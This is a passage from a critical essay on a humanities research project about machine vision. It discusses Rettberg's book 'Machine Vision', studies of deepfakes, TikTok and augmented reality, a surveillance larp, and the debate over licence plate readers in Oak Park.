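Augmented reality is among the most positively portrayed technologies in the database, but in a 2021 article Marianne Gunderson analysed three dystopian science fiction works on screen that portray it negatively. As Rettberg and colleagues summarise her argument, augmented reality in these works forms a "grid of intelligibility" that fixes people's identities, ranks them and prescribes how they interact. If glasses displayed a rating above every stranger's head, for example, the wearer would know immediately whom to avoid, and the stranger would have no say in it.

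Gunderson's analysis and the database result can both be right. The same display may help the person wearing the glasses and oppress the person with the low rating, and a single label for the whole work can't show who benefits. But three dystopias are bound to be gloomy, so they reveal little about how fiction usually portrays augmented reality.

Gunderson also studied horror stories that amateurs post on NoSleep, a Reddit forum. She and Nuno Atalaia examined stories in which voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa become monsters, and found the same monstrous figures in Amazon's own advertisements. Their article, *Alexa's Monstrous Agency*, was in peer review in June 2024. They connect the overlap to anxiety about the blurred boundary between human and machine agency, which is close to the subject of Gunderson's doctoral thesis, *The Nexus of Algorithmic Visions*. But voice assistants mostly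 listen, so this is evidence about smart devices more than about machine vision.

### Does fiction shape the technology?

Four members of the team edited *Cultural Representations of Machine Vision*, a special collection of articles in Open Library of Humanities. Its premise is that culture is a rich source for understanding how machine vision affects society and where it may be heading. Rettberg and colleagues go further in their final report, writing that imaginaries "drive technology and actively shape it". They are using Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's 2009 concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of what a technology is and will do that shapes how people build and use it.

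Fiction plausibly affects expectations. In *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary*, Weber discusses *Slaughterbots*, a viral 2017 video about swarms of tiny armed drones with facial recognition. She suggests that it may be one of the most influential drone imaginaries so far. Kronman traced *CV Dazzle* from Harvey's designs to YouTube make-up tutorials and a novel by Doctorow. These examples show ideas reaching an audience, and the tutorials also show people using them.

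It is harder to show that creative works influence engineering. That would require design documents, or interviews with engineers who changed a product because of something they had watched or read, and a database of creative works contains neither. A resemblance between a film and a later device isn't enough, because writers and game designers also borrow from engineers. For example, the green night vision in *Call of Duty 4* comes from real equipment. Solberg points out that popular culture still uses the green tint even though newer devices can show the night in full colour.

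## What did the project find about how people live with machine vision?

The team studied what people do with machine vision outside fiction, looking at hobbyists who make deepfakes, companies that sell the technology, people who feel that an app understands them, and a suburb that argued about buying cameras. These studies are few and mostly small. Their most common finding, according to Rettberg and colleagues, is that people develop, use and picture machine vision differently from place to place, so nobody can work out its effects from the technology alone.

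### Deepfakes and company websites in China

Gabriele de Seta, the project's ethnographer, studied deepfakes in China, where they are called *huanlian*, "changing faces". In *Huanlian, or Changing Faces* (2021), he followed the technique through consumer apps, commercial services and communities of practice, groups of people who learn a craft from one another. He also documented what creators do together on video streaming platforms. He used three case studies to argue that researchers should study each use of deep learning in its local setting.

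This modest conclusion is useful because public discussion of deepfakes often starts from deception, which doesn't describe a hobbyist who swaps faces to impress other hobbyists very well. Three cases are enough to show that such practices exist and differ, but not how common each one is or what viewers make of the results.

In *Imagining Machine Vision* (2023), De Seta and Anya Shchetvina then analysed the words and pictures on the websites of leading Chinese machine vision companies, looking for a sociotechnical imaginary, or shared picture of the technology. Rettberg and colleagues explain that the field, which ranges from QR code scanners to automated vehicles, is so complex that researchers, companies, governments and users all rely on imagination to understand it. A camera on a pole looks the same whether or not software is matching the faces below, so a city official who wants to buy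 a face-matching system may depend heavily on the seller's pictures.

De Seta and Shchetvina found a single, cohesive imaginary across the websites, which the companies expressed in four "visual registers", or distinct styles of image. The websites are good evidence of how an industry wants to look, but they can't show whether customers believe what they see. They also present only one side of the imaginary, since the team thinks that government rules, science fiction and users' beliefs contribute to it too. In another study, published in 2023, de Seta used patents, company documents, advertising, observation and interviews with professionals to trace how the QR code became what he calls an "infrastructural gateway".

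### Feeling seen by TikTok

Marianne Gunderson studied what people mean when they say that TikTok's algorithm "sees" them by collecting tweets that contained both "TikTok" and "algorithm" and sorting them by theme. According to Rettberg and colleagues' summary, people imagined the algorithm as an "intimate other" and as a device that watches them, and a third theme was "algorithmic intensity". The first two can describe the same feed, since someone may enjoy feeling understood by an app and also notice how closely it must have tracked them. The article was in peer review in June 2024.

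The tweets are probably the project's most direct evidence about machines and people's sense of themselves, because people wrote them without a researcher asking. But people are more likely to tweet about an algorithm when it has delighted or unsettled them, so the tweets are weak evidence about users who never think about it. A feed's algorithm can also infer a person's tastes from what they watch, without analysing any image of them, so the study is as much about algorithms in general as about machine vision.

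In a 2019 paper, Rettberg argued that camera software that helps select which pictures to take and the ranking of images on social media together make people's photographs less diverse. In a 2020 paper, she proposed situated data analysis, a method for comparing how a platform presents the same data to different audiences and for different purposes.

### Three days under a benevolent AI

The team also ran a live-action role-playing game (larp), *Sivilisasjonens venterom* ("The Civilisation's Waiting Room"), which 40 people played from 21 to 23 November 2021. About half were researchers and half were experienced larpers. The game is set after an apocalypse, in a small society run by a benevolent AI that uses extensive surveillance to regulate it. It begins when refugees arrive from the wastelands and the society processes them for possible citizenship. Rettberg and colleagues wanted players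 to explore the tension between surveillance as protection and surveillance as oppression. The setting suits that purpose because refugees who badly want to be let in have a good reason to accept being watched.

Two publications came out of the larp. Malthe Stavning Erslev, one of the players, wrote *A Mimetic Method* (2022), about studying ideas of AI by acting them out. Kristian Bjørkelo and three members of the team gave a conference paper on using larps to explore ethical attitudes to surveillance. The team therefore seems to have learned mostly about the method. The final report doesn't say whether anyone left with a different view of surveillance, or whether the researchers and the larpers reacted differently. Interviews before and after the game could have addressed both, although 40 volunteers, half of them academics, would still be a poor guide to public opinion. The team also commissioned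 a larp for children aged 10 to 14, and about 50 played it.

From 19 March to 28 August 2021, visitors to the exhibition at the University Museum of Bergen faced similar choices about ethical problems, such as whether schools should use face recognition to measure pupils' attitudes and feelings. The final report describes the exhibits but gives no results from the visitors' choices.

### The argument of *Machine Vision*

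Rettberg's 2023 book combines the fiction, the history and her own fieldwork. She uses the idea of the assemblage, which also shaped the team's database, to avoid claiming either that technology determines how people live or that people simply determine what technology does. In the book, the assemblage includes laws, local history and emotions such as fear.

The first chapter, "Seeing More", is about tools that extend human sight. Rettberg argues that these tools also change their users and depend on what those users already know. Early observers who looked at the moon through a telescope drew it as smooth, because they believed it was. Galileo recognised the shadows as mountains and valleys because he had trained in linear perspective, which included exercises in shading complicated solid shapes.

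"Seeing Differently" is about how machines sense the world. Rettberg's examples include Soviet filmmakers of the 1920s, who celebrated the camera for seeing in ways people can't, and her family's robot vacuum cleaner, Alfred, which photographs obstacles and sends her the pictures. In the published transcript of a podcast interview with her, Rettberg and Rettberg (2025), *Off Center Episode 14*, her husband, Scott Rettberg, recalls that one picture showed his favourite hat, which had been missing under the sofa for about six months. Alfred had registered the hat only as an obstacle, and it took a person to recognise it.

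"Seeing Everything" is about surveillance, and most of it concerns the suburb of Chicago discussed below.

Rettberg's chapter "Being Seen" examines how algorithms see people. Machine learning favours the most common patterns in its data, so she calls its gaze "normalising". A filter that smooths skin and makes a face more symmetrical also reminds the user what she is supposed to look like. The chapter also compares two shops. On Tansøy, a Norwegian island with fewer than 100 inhabitants, customers let themselves into the unstaffed grocery with a bank card, and the owner can go fishing while cameras monitor the shop. At an Amazon Fresh store near Chicago, hundreds of cameras track what each customer takes from the shelves. Rettberg suspects that the store's main purpose may be to collect data about customers.

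By Rettberg's account, the Norwegian shops use little or no AI, while Amazon's system recognises both shoppers and goods. Although the technologies differ, Modarelli (2025), who reviewed the book for the journal *PULSE*, takes the two shops as proof that "identical technologies" can work very differently in different cultures. Culture probably matters here, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from culture and how much from the equipment.

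The last of the five chapters, "Seeing Less", covers what machine vision misses and how people evade it. In 2018 a member of the German art collective Peng! obtained a passport with a photograph that blended her face with an EU commissioner's. Rettberg connects such stunts to the trickster of folktales, a weaker character who wins by wit. She also points out that being invisible to a camera helps a protester who wants to avoid identification but shuts out someone whose face the passport gate fails to recognise.

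### Licence plate readers in Oak Park

Rettberg spent the first half of 2022 in Oak Park, a fairly wealthy suburb on the edge of Chicago, while she was a visiting researcher in the city. Just after midnight on 7 November 2021, people in two cars had shot at each other on a residential street there, and a neighbour's doorbell camera had recorded part of it. Residents campaigned for more safety, and some suggested speed bumps and cul-de-sacs. Changing the roads required a long approval process, but installing surveillance cameras did not, because the United States regulates them lightly.

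The police asked the village board for twenty licence plate readers from Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017. Its cameras photograph every passing car, and the police can search the records by number plate, colour and make, or even a dent or roof rack. The board split three to three. The president cast the deciding vote in favour but cut the number of cameras to eight.

Most towns buy these cameras without debate, so Rettberg asks why Oak Park debated them. Much of her answer is local history. Attackers twice firebombed the home of Percy Julian, a Black chemist, and his wife, the sociologist Anna Johnson Julian, after they moved there in 1951. The town later worked hard for integration, but when Rettberg wrote, its police were still stopping Black pedestrians six times as often as white ones. Some residents therefore saw the cameras as a way to catch criminals, while others saw them as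 giving the police one more reason to stop people like themselves. Opponents cited a case in Colorado, where police forced a Black family out of their car at gunpoint because the Flock system had wrongly matched the car to a list of stolen vehicles. Attitudes don't always follow racial lines. Rettberg describes a mostly Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, that raised money to buy 125 doorbell cameras for its neighbourhood.

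Fear is the other part of her answer. She installed Neighbors, an app where people share videos from their doorbell cameras, and the first video she saw showed a carjacking. She noticed only days later that it had happened miles away. She argues that fear and distrust make people want cameras, and that the videos then make them more afraid. Studies that link crime news to fear make the second effect plausible. But she had no measurements of fear in Oak Park before and after people bought cameras, and violent crime in Chicago had risen since the start of the pandemic, so some residents may simply have been responding to that.

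During Rettberg's stay, two young men attacked her husband on a station platform and broke his arm. Cameras recorded the assault but didn't prevent it, or three more at the same station over the next hour and a half. The footage later helped identify the attackers. Rettberg writes that the experience made it impossible for her to be objective. Modarelli calls the personal approach the book's "secret weapon". It conveys how quickly a confident newcomer can become afraid of the train, but it draws on one visitor's experience over a few months.

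Scott Rettberg, the victim, draws a somewhat different lesson. In the interview with his wife, he says he was frustrated less by the cameras' presence than by nobody having used them properly. Software could perhaps have flagged the attack and alerted the police. Jill Walker Rettberg replies that the station's main problem was its lack of staff, and that people are too quick to assume that cameras are enough on their own. Both could be right, since an automatic alert is only useful if somebody is close enough to respond.

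There is better evidence on whether cameras reduce crime. Rettberg relies on a review, led by the criminologist Eric Piza, of 76 studies of ordinary surveillance cameras. It found about 14% less vehicle and property crime and 26% less drug-related crime, but no significant effect on violent crime. The benefits appeared only where the cameras came with other measures, such as more police patrols, and the American studies found no reduction of any kind. In her conclusion, Rettberg writes that "there is no evidence that more surveillance reduces crime", a stronger claim than the review supports.

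None of the 76 studies covered automated systems like Flock's. Oak Park's village manager had also told the board that the cameras were for investigating crimes, not deterring them. The relevant test would be how many crimes the police solve with the cameras, and how many innocent drivers they stop because of them. Rettberg has no figures for either, and notes that there was little systematic research on such systems when she wrote. Her case is much stronger evidence of how a town decides to buy surveillance than of whether the surveillance works.

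### Hope, and who gets to choose

The book ends with a short conclusion called "Hope". In the interview, Rettberg says she chose the title because people in the humanities are well trained in criticising things and should also help to build something better. Her hope follows from her theory. If a technology's effects depend on the assemblage around it, people can alter those effects by changing the law, the owner or the purpose, even if the technology itself is here to stay. She also draws on Jane Bennett's idea that anxiety makes people politically passive, which is a reason not to leave readers merely frightened. She finds encouragement in tricksters, in play, and in images that connect people with the rest of nature, such as time-lapse films of melting glaciers. She closes by asking readers which assemblages they want to take part in.

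Oak Park offers some support for this. Residents objected, and the board bought eight cameras where the police had wanted twenty.

The most searching criticism comes from Michelsen's (2024) review, *Who Sees with Machines?* She praises the Oak Park chapter but objects that the closing question assumes people can choose. The family in Colorado never chose to be in Flock's system, and Michelsen points out that not everyone can play the trickster. She also wonders whether having fun with selfie filters might give people an illusion of agency that distracts them from the need for real change.

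Michelsen traces the problem to the word "we", which Rettberg uses throughout. In her introduction, Rettberg warns that a universal "we" can be oppressive and asks readers to take hers as an invitation. Michelsen knows the passage but thinks Rettberg still falls into a universal "we", particularly towards the end. She is right about the ending, where Rettberg's list of things she loves, from video calls to the vacuum cleaner, describes a life in which machine vision mostly works as its user wants. The visual theorist Johanna Drucker, whose review is otherwise enthusiastic, makes a similar point more gently, suggesting that Rettberg may be hopeful because she lives in a society with a degree of civility and respect.

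Michelsen also complains that the book isn't very posthuman. It draws on theories that move humans out of the centre, yet every chapter title is about human seeing. Modarelli agrees that some readers will find this not radical enough. When readers of her draft raised the same objection, Rettberg answered that she can't help seeing through human eyes and was writing for other humans. This is a reasonable defence, and Michelsen sees an advantage in it, because keeping people in view makes it possible to hold them responsible. Responsibility matters more than theoretical consistency when officers draw their guns because of a mistaken alert.

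Modarelli adds that the book sometimes feels more like an introduction than a cutting-edge contribution, and that specialists may want more about recent research on algorithms. The criticism is fair for the historical chapters, which rely largely on other scholars, but the Oak Park chapter is original work.

### The study of app users that never appeared

The application promised an ethnography of consumer apps covering both users and developers, but the final report does not describe one. The deepfake creators De Seta studied were users of a sort, though they were enthusiasts with an unusual skill. His analysis of company websites covered what firms publish and did not involve watching people design a product inside a firm. Nobody on the team seems to have followed a group of ordinary people over months of using filters.

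The pandemic may be part of the reason. De Seta joined in early 2020, just as fieldwork was becoming difficult almost everywhere, and much of the later research relied on material from the internet. But this is a guess, as Rettberg and colleagues attribute only the cancelled workshops to the pandemic.

The gap matters most for the second research question, whether editing images every day leads people to see the world and themselves as malleable. Neither the book nor the final report answers it. The final report repeats the question near the beginning but lists no finding about it. In the book's conclusion, Rettberg says three questions had occupied her, about agency, trust and truth, and algorithmic bias.

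Her discussion of selfie filters comes closest. It suggests that a filter that pulls every face towards the same ideal may make people feel less free to choose how they look, which is rather different from malleability. But she bases this on how the software works and on trying apps herself and with her children and friends, so it remains a hypothesis about other users.

Rettberg had expected filters and deepfakes to make people lose trust in images. To her surprise, she came to think that trust in many kinds of images had grown, because Americans who distrusted their institutions were turning to cameras instead. Her evidence is mostly the spread of surveillance and doorbell cameras, but people who trust those cameras may still doubt the photographs they see on Instagram.
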